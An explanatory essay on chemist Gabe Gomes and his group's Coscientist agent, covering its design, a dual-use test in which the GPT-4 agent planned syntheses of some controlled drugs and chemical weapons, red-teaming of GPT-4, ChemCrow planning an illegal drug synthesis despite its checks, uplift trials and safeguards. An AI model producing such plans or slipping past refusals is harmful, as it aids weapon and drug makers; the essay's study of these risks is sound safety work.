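# Gabe Gomes on the misuse of AI-run chemistry labs and how to guard against it

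## Who Gabe Gomes is and what Coscientist does

Gabe Gomes is a Brazilian chemist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His research group built Coscientist, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that plans and runs chemistry experiments from a request in plain English. Coscientist is an agent, meaning that it takes a series of steps towards a goal, using a large language model (LLM) connected to tools such as web search and laboratory robots. An LLM is an AI model trained on text that writes, reasons and produces code. The group described a first version of Coscientist in April 2023. Since then, Gomes has held that systems of this kind could help someone make illegal drugs or chemical weapons, but also that scientists should develop them fast. Knowledge and tools that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends are called dual use.

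Carnegie Mellon University's profile page, *Gabe Gomes*, outlines his career. He studied in Rio de Janeiro, took a doctorate at Florida State University in 2018, worked in Toronto under Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a pioneer of machine learning in chemistry, and started his own group at Carnegie Mellon in January 2022. He advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2023–2024 and has also advised the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He said on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Breaking Boundaries*, "I'm not a policy person," and described his role as giving clear information to the people who are.

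### A laboratory that chemists might not use

Coscientist "came from a worry", Gomes said in Scientific American's *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab*. Carnegie Mellon was spending about $50 million on a cloud lab, where robots and technicians carry out experiments that users submit remotely as code. On The Cognitive Revolution, he compared it to cloud computing, with a warehouse of hundreds of kinds of scientific instruments in place of rows of processors. Emerald Cloud Lab, which Carnegie Mellon alumni founded in South San Francisco, already ran a commercial cloud lab and partnered with the university to build the campus version.

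Emerald's users write code in its own Symbolic Lab Language, and many bench chemists and biologists do not program at all, so Gomes feared that his colleagues would not use Emerald. His group had been trying to fine-tune older language models for scientific tasks since October 2022, with little success. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, he saw that a model might translate an English request into instructions for the machines. Four weeks later he and two doctoral students posted their first paper, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023), *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, which this account calls the April 2023 preprint.

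### From a sentence to an experiment

The peer-reviewed version followed in December, with Ben Kline of Emerald as a fourth author. In that article, the Nature paper for short, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, set out how the parts fit together. At the centre is a Planner, a copy of GPT-4 whose standing instructions allow it four commands:

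- GOOGLE passes a question to another LLM, which turns it into search queries, opens web pages and sends back an answer.
- DOCUMENTATION retrieves and summarises the relevant parts of an equipment manual.
- PYTHON runs code, for example to work out volumes, inside an isolated container that protects the user's computer from a bad program.
- EXPERIMENT sends finished code to a robot or a cloud lab, or else produces a written procedure for a person to follow by hand.

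The user's request starts a loop in which the Planner issues a command, receives the result as a new message, and uses it to choose the next command. The Planner receives error messages the same way, so the system can fix its own code. If the request is detailed enough, no one has to answer further questions.

Two of these tools make up for weaknesses of GPT-4. LLMs are unreliable at arithmetic, and a reaction needs the right proportions, so the Planner writes a short program to do the calculations. GPT-4 also lacked information about Emerald's language and about any equipment released after its training data ended, so the group had software search the manuals. The software converted each section of a manual, and the Planner's question, into a string of numbers representing its meaning, then retrieved the sections whose numbers were closest to the question's. The general technique is now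 called retrieval-augmented generation.

Web search also made a measurable difference. The group asked several models for procedures to make seven common compounds, including aspirin and ibuprofen, and graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 as a pass. Only GPT-4 with web search passed on ibuprofen. It did slightly worse than some of the models without search on two very common compounds. The group acknowledges that the grading was subjective. Still, the ibuprofen result suggests that one cannot judge what an agent can do from what its underlying model learned in training.

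### The coupling reactions

The most demanding test was to carry out Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions. Both use palladium as a catalyst to join carbon atoms from two different molecules, and drug makers rely on them heavily. Akira Suzuki shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this kind of work.

The group gave Coscientist a liquid handler, a benchtop robot that moves measured drops between small wells on a plate. One plate held stock solutions: several possible starting materials, two catalysts, two bases and a solvent. A second plate sat on a module that heats and shakes it. The manufacturer had released that module after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have learned to operate it in training. The system had to work out which ingredients belonged to which reaction, how much of each to use and how to drive the robot.

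Coscientist began by searching the web, and over repeated runs about half of the pages it retrieved came from Wikipedia. It chose suitable partners for each reaction, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. It produced an accurate procedure in under four minutes, according to Stoughton in *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, an article for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which helped fund the work. The program then failed because it used a wrong method name for the heater-shaker. Coscientist looked up the manual and corrected the line, and the second version ran. Boiko analysed the resulting liquids by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture and identifies each component by the masses of its fragments. The signals matched those of reference samples of the two expected products.

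This is good evidence that an LLM agent could get from a one-line request to a real product in 2023, though it shows less than some of the publicity implied. Stoughton opens by saying that the AI "nailed it on the first try", which is true of the chemistry but not of the code. The team chose and supplied the chemicals. People also moved the plates by hand, although Boiko and colleagues state that no human made any of the decisions. So there was no human in the loop in the engineering sense, which requires a person to review or approve an action before the system takes it.

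The coupling reactions ran on the robot in Gomes's own laboratory, not in a cloud lab. Coscientist's task at the Emerald cloud lab was more modest. It wrote code for a standard chemical analysis of a caffeine sample, and the code ran, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample. The authors took the bubble as a sign that cloud labs need automated quality control. A reader of Carnegie Mellon University's December 2023 press release, *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery*, could easily think that the whole process, from a sentence to a new molecule, had already worked remotely.

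Gomes himself is enthusiastic but less sweeping when he has time to talk. He told Stoughton that this was the first time a "non-organic intelligence" had planned, designed and executed such a reaction. On the podcast he spoke of "very powerful intelligent machines that sometimes make absolutely stupid mistakes". He was similarly careful about another result in the Nature paper. GPT-4 had 20 attempts to find high-yielding conditions in published reaction data, and it outscored a standard statistical method. Gomes called his model comparable or better, and added that the version of the statistical method his team had tested was not especially powerful.

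### Why a link to equipment matters

When a chatbot describes a synthesis, somebody still has to judge whether the text is right, obtain the chemicals, and have the equipment and skill to use them. In an interview with Smith (2025) in *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research*, Gomes and MacKnight similarly distinguish a "passive" LLM, which answers from its training, from an "active" one, which can query databases and operate instruments. They favour the active kind, partly for safety, because tools ground the model's answers in real data. "Hallucinations in chemistry aren't just an annoyance. They can be dangerous," they said, referring to the false but fluent statements that LLMs sometimes produce.

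That argument seems right, but connecting a model to equipment also creates risks. When a passive model proposes an unsafe mixture, a chemist has a chance to notice before making it, but an active system can mix it first. Gomes told Stoughton that such systems "significantly decrease the entry barrier for basically any field", and gave the example of a biologist with no training in Suzuki reactions who wants to use one. The barrier drops equally for someone with worse intentions. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, added that a remote laboratory's software interface provides no way to tell whether a person or an AI wrote the instructions it receives.

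The Coscientist of 2023 removed some obstacles by making planning and programming easy, but it did not procure chemicals, and Gomes said that robots that handle liquids well still do badly with solids. His group took the danger seriously. They ran a dual-use test, which checked whether the agent would plan the synthesis of chemical weapons and controlled substances (drugs whose manufacture and possession the law restricts), and they withheld the agent's full code.

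Gomes's warnings of 2023 concerned Coscientist, which is much weaker than the systems now in use. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes a project that OpenAI announced in June 2026, in which Molecule.one's AI and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose a research area in organic chemistry, proposed and ranked ideas, and ran the experiments. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) describes a closed-loop laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that picks questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes. Carnegie Mellon's own facilities have also grown. The university's *Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry Selected by NSF*, from July 2026, describes a platform that joins more than 80 robotically controlled instruments across two cloud labs, with up to $20 million from NSF over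 four years.

### His commercial interests

Gomes has had a stake in three businesses close to this subject, and he has disclosed all of them.

Gomes joined the AI Scientific Advisory Board of Emerald Cloud Lab, according to the declaration of interests in the Nature paper, after the experiments were done and the conclusions drawn. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described himself as the company's AI scientific expert. He and Boiko also co-founded aithera.ai, which he said on the podcast would sell a version of Coscientist "with all the guardrails", meaning technical or procedural checks that stop a system from assisting harmful requests. The third business is eνals, a consultancy that evaluates AI models for science.

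It is unclear whether Gomes still has all of these affiliations in late 2026. He was still at Carnegie Mellon when Scientific American interviewed him for its March 2026 issue. His university profile, as of November 2025, listed him as co-founder of eνals but did not mention Emerald or aithera.ai. He may have left both companies, or the biography may just have been too short to include them. It is therefore safest to treat both as interests he held when he made his best-known statements.

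His company roles bear on some of his opinions more than others. In the April 2023 preprint, Boiko and colleagues called fully monitored cloud labs "a safer choice" than machines that merely have a remote connection. In 2025 Gomes and MacKnight argued that current methods for evaluating LLMs are insufficient. As an adviser to a cloud lab and a founder of an evaluation firm, Gomes stands to gain if people accept those claims. That is a reason to check them against other evidence, but not to dismiss them. His warnings about misuse do not obviously benefit his companies.

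### The record of his statements

- **11 April 2023:** Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes post the preprint, with a section on safety.
- **December 2023:** Nature publishes the paper on the 20th. The university and NSF issue accounts that quote Gomes, and news outlets interview him.
- **About the turn of 2023–24:** Gomes talks for more than an hour and a half on The Cognitive Revolution.
- **30 June 2025:** Carnegie Mellon publishes the interview with Gomes and MacKnight, to accompany MacKnight, Boiko and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking chemical research in the age of large language models*.
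- **March 2026:** Scientific American prints an edited interview.

The podcast was most likely recorded in late December 2023 or January 2024. Its web page gives the date as 1 January 1970, a common sign of a blank date field because many computer systems count time from that day. Labenz introduces the Nature paper as already published, which puts the recording after 20 December 2023. He also refers to the "8 or 9 months" since the group's early work, and Gomes mentions a summit in South Korea, held in May 2024, as still to come.

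These sources differ in how directly they give his views. Gomes wrote the two papers with others and answered the 2025 questions together with MacKnight. The press accounts mix short quotations with the writers' paraphrase. The podcast is the fullest record of Gomes speaking for himself, but its transcript garbles names and sometimes whole sentences, so it can be quoted only where the meaning is clear.

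## What he thinks could go wrong

Gomes's 2023 warnings rest on a small dual-use experiment in the April 2023 preprint. Boiko and colleagues chose compounds from Schedules I and II, the most tightly restricted US controlled-substance lists, and from a list of known chemical weapons. They asked the agent to make each compound but stopped at the planning stage, and they warned readers not to try making any of them.

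Four of the 11 prompts (36%) produced a synthesis plan, and in those runs the agent then looked for documentation on how to carry it out. It refused the other seven, two of them (heroin and mustard gas) immediately and five only after searching the web. Gomes and his colleagues called the 36% alarming, and the late refusals worried them even more. They thought that a determined user could get round the refusals, and that the agent would recognise unfamiliar threats less reliably than well-known ones.

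With only 11 prompts, a standard 95% interval around 36% would run from roughly 15% to 65%, even if the compounds had been a random sample. The preprint's caption also labels all 11 compounds, including mustard gas, as controlled substances, so the 36% figure does not separate drugs from weapons.

The main text of the Nature paper has only one sentence on the test, pointing to a "brief dual-use study" in the supplementary information, with no counts, so the figures above come from the preprint. Boiko and colleagues write of "potential concerns" in Nature, which is milder than the preprint's statement that such systems raise "substantial concerns" about safety and dual use.

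### What a plan is worth

The test shows only whether the agent would try. GPT-4's built-in refusals failed to stop it in about a third of cases, which was worth knowing less than a month after the model's release. But the preprint reports no check on whether the four plans would have worked. There is reason to doubt they would, because even the agent's plan for aspartame, an ordinary sweetener, left a small group of atoms off the molecule.

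The group did not compare Coscientist with a person using a search engine. A patient reader could have found many of the public web pages it relied on. The group also did not test whether someone without training could follow one of the plans, and no ethical experiment could test that directly with a nerve agent or an illegal drug.

Some press coverage overstated the results of the team's tests, which showed that Coscientist would write plans for some controlled drugs and chemical weapons, not that it could make them. Chemistry World's *First GPT-4-powered AI lab assistant independently directs key organic reactions* describes the coupling reactions accurately but reports that the tests show Coscientist "can produce controlled drugs and chemical weapons when prompted". That claim is the reporter's paraphrase, not a quotation from Gomes, who told Chemistry World that his group was working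 on some of these problems but "the reality is also that we need help".

### How he ranks the dangers

Gomes said on The Cognitive Revolution that he had slept badly for quite a few months because of what his group had seen. They had followed up a hint from earlier safety testing of GPT-4 as far as they could, and concluded that they should be "responsible but not alarmist".

Gomes worried most about the misuse of existing tools. When Labenz asked about an AI that improves its own chips and design and then runs out of control, Gomes replied, "I'm not worried about that, at least in the now at all." He regarded such scenarios as what-ifs that nobody can yet assess, and added, "I worry much more about things that are already out in the world." He also feared that one bad incident could lead people to throw away the benefits, which he believed were larger than the harms.

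Some people dismiss the problem because they have seen something like it in cybersecurity, and he told them it is not the same. To those who call it doomsday, he said "no way". He thought that tools are neither good nor bad and that what matters is the user's intent. He preferred to compare the problem to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism new abilities, sometimes dangerous ones, partly to learn what threats are possible. He acknowledged that this research is controversial and said he was not recommending it as a model. The dual-use test is a little like this research, since the group asked for dangerous things to find out what the system would do.

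Part of this ranking is hard to check. Gomes said that many of the things that would worry him most "are certainly not available anywhere", and he hinted that a good deal happens out of public view. He may well have seen more problems than the published evidence shows, which consists of 11 prompts. He also limited his lack of concern about runaway self-improvement to the time he was speaking ("at least in the now"), and he was talking about systems of the GPT-4 generation. It would be a mistake to quote it as his opinion of the models of late 2026.

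His interest in misuse has since extended beyond chemistry. He and MacKnight, with six co-authors, published "Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models" in PLOS Computational Biology in 2025, and the National Academies cite the article.

### Accidents

By 2025 Gomes was also talking about harm that could occur without bad intent. In their joint interview with Smith, he and MacKnight warned that an LLM might suggest mixing incompatible chemicals or give a wrong synthesis procedure, causing a serious laboratory hazard or harming the environment. They pointed out that even a minor error in how a model represents a molecule can completely change the result.

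Connecting the model to tools, as they recommend, should reduce false procedures. *Risks of AI scientists*, a paper from September 2025, describes a problem that this does less to prevent. An AI can follow every step correctly and still generate a toxic gas or a dangerous by-product. The paper compares this to code that looks free of bugs but fails when run. An experienced chemist often foresees such a hazard, but an AI system may not.

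This evidence doesn't show how often such accidents happen, but the mechanism is plausible, and the person at risk is an ordinary student or researcher. A model that invents procedures endangers an honest chemist who trusts it, but it also hinders someone trying to make a poison. More accurate models should therefore reduce the risk of accidents and increase the risk of misuse.

### How the 2023 alarm looks to Andrew White

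Andrew White saw this happen before Gomes did. White, then a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, co-authored ChemCrow, a chemistry agent similar to Coscientist whose first preprint also appeared in April 2023. In 2022, OpenAI recruited him to its red team, outside experts who tried to make GPT-4 produce harmful output before its release. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) opens with White using the model to suggest an entirely new nerve agent, with plug-ins that gave it access to scientific papers and other sources.

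White later gave a more complicated account on The Cognitive Revolution's *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*, recorded in late 2024. When he first asked GPT-4 how to make nerve agents, the answers spooked him. Then he drew the structures, traced the atoms between steps, and found that the answers were made up. For a couple of months he thought there was nothing to worry about, but he changed his mind again when he connected the model to tools, because the chemistry improved and OpenAI's early safety measures stopped working. He had also tested o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 trained to reason at length before answering. It came close to completing some ambitious tasks but got stuck on key steps, and he thought the next release might get past them.

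In a January 2026 interview for Latent Space's *Automating Science*, White said ChemCrow had set off a "crazy storm". The US national security adviser presented the paper to the president, and security agencies asked White what it meant for explosives and nuclear weapons. "I don't think it came to pass," he said of the first wave of fears. The question at the time, he said, was how far a lack of knowledge holds back people who want to cause harm. He thinks that it mostly did not in the case of the 2023 models, because the relevant facts were already public and much of the difficulty lies in obtaining and processing material.

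White also described a second wave, in which models help with troubleshooting in real time or with the computational side of the work. Such scenarios had seemed too far-fetched to consider two years earlier, but he now finds some of them realistic. When the hosts asked whether people should spend more time on safety, he said he had not fully formed an opinion.

White knows the subject as well as anyone outside government, but like Gomes he has a stake in the answer, because he runs two organisations that automate science. His view of the first wave fits what he and a colleague report about honest chemists. In *Looking back and to the future after four-plus years of language*, a review of their own old predictions, Hocky and White (2026) judged that LLMs were beginning to show promise in chemical synthesis but that chemists had not widely adopted them for it. Automated laboratories were still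 limited to a few examples. If trained chemists with money and legal supplies were barely using these tools for synthesis, probably few amateurs were succeeding with them. However, Hocky and White finished the review in February 2026, before OpenAI and Molecule.one announced their chemistry project.

### What experiments have found since

Researchers call the extra capability that a person gains from an AI system "uplift". To measure it for chemical weapons, developers still rely heavily on written tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) assesses the chemical risk of a new language model with WMDP-Chem, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. The report states that a high score does not demonstrate an ability to develop or use a weapon.

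*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a broader approach, which combines the same 408-question chemistry test with studies of people using the model. A model crosses Amazon's danger threshold if its expert-level guidance would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what public tools already allow. Nova 2.0 Lite scored within the usual range for leading models on the knowledge tests, but this is weak evidence either way because someone can do well on an exam without being able to do the lab work.

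Most trials that measure what people can actually do have been in biology. They apply to Gomes's worry only by analogy, but they are the best evidence available.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an early study in which the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had an LLM. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). With 15 teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

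Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (July 2025) describes a study with OpenAI in a working laboratory. AI guided non-experts through engineering *E. coli* bacteria to make insulin and then purifying the insulin. Los Alamos concluded that AI can raise novices' skills, which could be beneficial or harmful. Its summary gives no success rates and mentions no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how much the AI helped.

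The most informative trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Novices did a series of lab tasks that model the production of a virus from genetic material. Of these novices, 77 had access to LLMs and 76 had only the internet. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with LLMs completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

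The study found no clear benefit from LLMs, but it can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The ratio of the LLM group's success rate to the other group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. The LLM group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Among people who stayed for the full study, 80% of those with LLMs succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference was statistically significant, but the comparison excludes everyone who dropped out, which weakens the protection that random assignment gives against bias.

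The results are very different for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had ordinary internet access on written and coding problems in biology. LLMs raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. On many of the tests, novices with LLMs came close to human experts or beat them. The exception was a long virology exercise for which the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, where the LLM group scored 0.53 and the others 0.58. The researchers suspect that supplying the paper removed the need to search the literature, which suggests that finding the right source is a large part of how LLMs help.

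Together, the two 2026 trials indicate that LLMs of that period gave novices substantial help with answering questions but much less with carrying out a long procedure by hand. This fits White's view of the first wave. Reports of chatbots giving dangerous answers therefore need careful reading. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, discusses a New York Times investigation in which public chatbots gave biosecurity experts strikingly detailed suggestions about pathogens. Like the dual-use test, the investigation shows that the systems will answer, but because the people asking were experts, it does not show whether a novice could have used the answers.

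### What would settle it

The bench trial is less reassuring about Coscientist than about chatbots. The trial's participants had to do the lab work by hand, and most of them failed. Gomes is concerned about an agent that can also operate the equipment, which could remove part of the obstacle that stopped them. None of these experiments gave novices an agent connected to a robot or a cloud lab.

These studies also leave out illegal drugs, which were half of what the dual-use test covered. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* counts uplift as material only in scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, and Amazon's threshold likewise concerns weapons. An agent that helped someone make a controlled drug would meet neither threshold, though illegal drug production is arguably the more likely misuse because it can be profitable.

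A fair test of Gomes's worry would give novices a harmless synthesis of realistic difficulty. Half would have an AI agent connected to laboratory equipment, and the other half would have the same equipment and a search engine. If the first group succeeded far more often, his worry would have the support it now lacks. A well-documented crime in which an agent supplied a step the offender could not have managed without it would also be strong evidence.

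A finding of no difference would weaken his case only if the trial used current models and enough people. With the bench trial's 6.6% success rate as the baseline, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling. His case would also weaken if investigators found that offenders with good plans still fail because they can't get the materials. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Sarin shortcut* (2025) disputes that this difficulty will last. It argues that official lists of restricted chemicals are static, while software can search for alternatives that the lists do not cover. It would take laboratory evidence to show that the alternatives software proposes actually work.

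## Safeguards, human oversight and the duties of developers

Near the end of the April 2023 preprint, Boiko and colleagues list four safeguards they say chemists and AI researchers should adopt "at the very least". Specialists would review sensitive experiments, software would flag harmful new compounds, people would keep the agent's data sources accurate, and security measures would keep out unauthorised users. Each recommendation is a few sentences long and leaves most practical questions open. Gomes wrote the list with his two students, and they disclose in the preprint that GPT-4 helped with the writing, so his interviews are a better guide to what he himself emphasises.

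### The recommendations in a working laboratory

The preprint recommends that a human approve "potentially sensitive experiments", especially those with harmful substances or methods. In practice, the agent would finish its plan and code, and the system would hold the job until a specialist approved it. The specialist would need to see the whole plan, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something dangerous. The preprint does not settle who decides that an experiment is sensitive. If the agent decides, it will not refer an experiment for review when it fails to recognise the danger.

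The volume of experiments also makes human review difficult. Gomes told Chemistry World that Coscientist had recently run more than 1,000 reactions in a weekend, or about one every three minutes, which is too many for anyone to examine each one properly. At that scale, a specialist would presumably have to approve reactions in batches, with fixed ingredients and limits.

For new compounds, Boiko and colleagues suggest a separate machine-learning model that checks a molecule's structure before the request reaches the agent. Drug companies already use software that predicts toxicity, but such a screen would raise many false alarms, since harmful requests are rare and many useful molecules are toxic. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and the screen catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The specialist would have to clear about 1,000 harmless requests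 to find the nine harmful ones.

The screening model is also dual use. He, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Control Risk for Potential Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in Science*, used a public toxicity predictor to rank compounds by danger. Near the top of the ranking, hazardous compounds were up to 22 times as common as in a random selection. A laboratory would therefore want its screen to return only a warning, and would have to keep users from accessing the model itself.

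Curating the data would mainly prevent accidents. It would involve keeping the equipment manuals current and steering the agent's web searches towards reliable sources. The preprint also suggests connecting the agent to Reaxys or SciFinder, two commercial databases of published chemistry. Better data would improve the plans of every user, including a malicious one. Curation would reduce misuse only if the curators also removed dangerous material, which the preprint does not propose.

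The recommended security measures are encryption and access control. Users would have accounts with permission for particular instruments and chemicals, and the system would record who ordered what. These measures should stop intruders, but they do much less to prevent misuse by a student or employee with a valid account. Nathan Labenz, who had tried to make GPT-4 write Emerald Cloud Lab's code before the model's release, told Gomes on The Cognitive Revolution that he could not find the documentation, and that keeping it out of public view might have been prudent. Gomes replied that it had been online when his group started. Once an agent can read the manual and write the code, an obscure programming language provides very little protection, so labs have to rely on the account controls.

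### What a cloud lab can catch

The preprint's preference for monitored cloud labs needs some independent support, given Gomes's later role at Emerald.

DJ Kleinbaum, who built Emerald, said in December 2023 that its software performs thousands of checks before it runs an experiment. These checks include making sure that the experiment is not building a bomb and that it will not make a solvent that melts the plastic tubing, he said, according to The Bradford Era, a Pennsylvania newspaper. The same article reports that Gomes's team had built similar guardrails but does not describe them.

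Both of Kleinbaum's examples concern damage to the laboratory, so they do not show that the checks would detect a customer making a small amount of an illegal drug by a method that is safe for the equipment. Gomes argued on the podcast that a cloud lab traces everything and stores an enormous amount of data about each experiment, so its operators know where a request came from. These records should deter some people and would help investigators afterwards, but they would not themselves stop an experiment.

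He then said that such measures were "definitely not enough" and "far from it". He had just mentioned Emerald's checks, but he next asked for more from AI engineers and the big AI companies, so he may have meant safeguards in general. Either way, his criticism seems to include Emerald, which he was advising, and this makes it more credible.

The preprint's comparison is reasonable, since a monitored facility is safer than a connected robot that nobody is watching, but a person with bad intentions can choose the robot. The coupling reactions ran on a liquid handler from Opentrons, whose machines Gomes described as very affordable, with open hardware and software. No cloud-lab operator screens what the owner of such a machine does with it. How much cloud-lab screening reduces misuse therefore depends on how hard it is to work without a cloud lab. Gomes's experiments suggest that for simple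 liquid handling it is not very hard.

### Whether good guardrails are possible

A week after the preprint appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted its safety section in a post on his website, *Using LLMs to Create Bioweapons*, and wrote that he was "not sure there are good ways to build guardrails" against this sort of thing. His title is misleading, because the dual-use test covered drugs and chemical weapons. Schneier gave no reasons for his doubt, but a reader argued in the comments that users can easily talk their way around a narrow ban on a subject, while a ban on anything dangerous would make an AI useless, because almost any information can contribute to a weapon.

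SciGuard, a system built by He and colleagues, provides a partial test of this doubt. It stands between the user and scientific software. For each request, an LLM checks hazard databases and regulations for the substances involved, compares the request with stored principles and examples, and then answers, asks for confirmation or refuses.

The team wrote 432 malicious requests in chemistry and biology. Of these, 255 named a particular substance, while the other 177 were phrased without one, as a person with little expertise might ask. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 as the least harmful. SciGuard, which runs on GPT-4, averaged 4.86, compared with 4.21 for GPT-4 alone. The team also wrote 115 innocent requests and reports that SciGuard remained helpful on them.

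SciGuard's average score of 4.86 out of 5 could conceal some very bad answers. If every answer had scored either 5 or 1, that average would mean about 15 of its 432 answers were fully harmful, compared with about 85 for GPT-4. That would be a large improvement, but even one fully harmful answer would be too many if it concerned a nerve agent.

There are also reasons to discount the result. The same team designed the system and the test. Three people checked GPT-4's grading on 60 answers and mostly agreed with it, but none of those answers came from SciGuard. More importantly, He and colleagues acknowledge that SciGuard depends on what users say about themselves and their aims, and that they did not consider jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety measures. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well SciGuard would resist a determined attacker, the person Gomes's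 group was most worried about.

The team also tested ChemCrow, an agent that Andrew White helped create. ChemCrow ran its checks for chemical weapons and explosives, then helped plan the synthesis of an illegal drug, a kind of harm those checks were not designed to catch.

ChemCrow gave less harmful answers than the underlying models did alone, and He and colleagues suggest that the extra information it looks up helps it decide. Searching the web may also be why Coscientist refused five of the dual-use prompts, although the preprint from Gomes's group treated it as a warning sign that Coscientist refused them only after searching.

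Schneier is probably right if he meant a guardrail that nobody can get past. But on this evidence guardrails are still worth building, since even a 2023 prototype reduced the harm from openly malicious requests. Gomes does not seem to have replied to him.

### Whom Gomes asks to act

The preprint calls on OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic to make "the strongest possible efforts" on the safety of their LLMs, and asks physical scientists to help them develop guardrails. This division of labour makes sense because only the developer can change how the model behaves, but it takes a chemist to recognise when an innocent-looking request is dangerous or an alarming answer is nonsense. White's work for OpenAI before the release of GPT-4 was an early example of such collaboration.

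Gomes holds his own group responsible for safeguards too, though he has said that it needs help. That is fair, because a university laboratory that pays for access to GPT-4 can add checks around the model but cannot retrain it.

On The Cognitive Revolution, he was more critical of the companies. He said that much had moved too slowly and that he wanted a stronger discussion with some of them. He defended Anthropic, whose Claude models some users found too cautious, and credited Google for not releasing its models right away. "Folks, let's take a pause here and think about consequences," he said. Governments had moved faster than he expected. He gave "massive kudos" to the UK AI Safety Institute, which he has also advised, for trying to make the work more formal.

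Stoughton paraphrases Gomes as saying that understanding what AI can and cannot do is the first step towards informed rules that prevent harmful uses. Gomes did not say that rules must wait for complete knowledge, and nobody will ever understand the models completely, since they change every few months. Some rules also produce knowledge: if models had to be tested for chemical misuse before release, for instance, regulators could use the results to decide what the next rule should cover.

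By 2026 Gomes's language had become more general. "It's up to society to minimize the downsides," he told Scientific American. This assigns responsibility much less firmly than the preprint does, because a company can ignore a duty that belongs to everybody. But the remark is weak evidence that his views had changed, since the interview was short and edited, the question was about what researchers should be careful of, and he did not withdraw the earlier demands in his answer.

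### What developers do, and how they test it

Two years after the preprint, the big developers had published safety frameworks, but these were still vague about particular dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body set up by leading AI companies, lists the usual methods. Developers train models to avoid harmful answers and refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor what users type and what the models write back. According to the brief, the frameworks do not specify which of these methods suit biological risks. The brief covers biology and applies to chemistry only by analogy, but the gap is much the same as the one Gomes wanted physical scientists to help fill.

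Monitoring matters most for an agent like Coscientist. Training affects only the model's tendencies, while a monitor can examine the request, the search results and the finished code before any of it reaches a robot. But a company that sees only the text passing through its model may not know what equipment the model is connected to.

Whether any of this works is a question of testing, and Gomes has been most specific about that. In their 2025 interview with Smith, he and MacKnight said that current evaluations often test only whether a model can retrieve knowledge. They proposed three changes:

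- Use information that appeared after the model's training, so that it cannot answer from memory.
- If the model uses tools, check whether it picks the right ones in a sensible order and adapts when one fails.
- Have human experts judge the answers alongside automated scoring, because fixed tests miss subtleties in chemical reasoning.

Gomes and MacKnight were discussing how useful a model would be in honest research, but their proposals also apply to misuse. In 2026, Amazon and the developers of Beam used multiple-choice chemistry tests, a kind of evaluation that Gomes and MacKnight consider inadequate. Gomes has a stake in an evaluation firm, but the 2026 biology trials support his view, since novices' gains on written questions did not clearly carry over to lab work.

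Anthropic has made some use of expert judgement, again in biology. It gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts then graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Removing the safeguards lets the company measure the most that the model could contribute, but these trials therefore do not show how well the safeguards work. Testing the safeguards requires a different experiment, in which skilled people try to get harmful help from the protected version.

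### When a person should be in the loop

Chemistry World reports that Gomes's team considers it important to keep a human in the loop when Coscientist takes on new tasks with unknown risks. For familiar work, he would allow full autonomy. "If you're doing something that has been done hundreds of times, it's safe," he said.

This is a sensible rule for preventing accidents. Repetition exposes the hazards of a procedure, and a robot following a known recipe may well be safer than a tired student. But repetition is a poor guide to misuse, because chemists have made many controlled substances hundreds of times. The standard route to an illegal drug would count as routine by this test alone, but it would go to a reviewer under the preprint's criterion, which is whether the substance or method could do harm. A laboratory needs both criteria, with full autonomy only for work that is both familiar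 and harmless. Gomes may have taken that for granted, since he was speaking briefly and about honest users.

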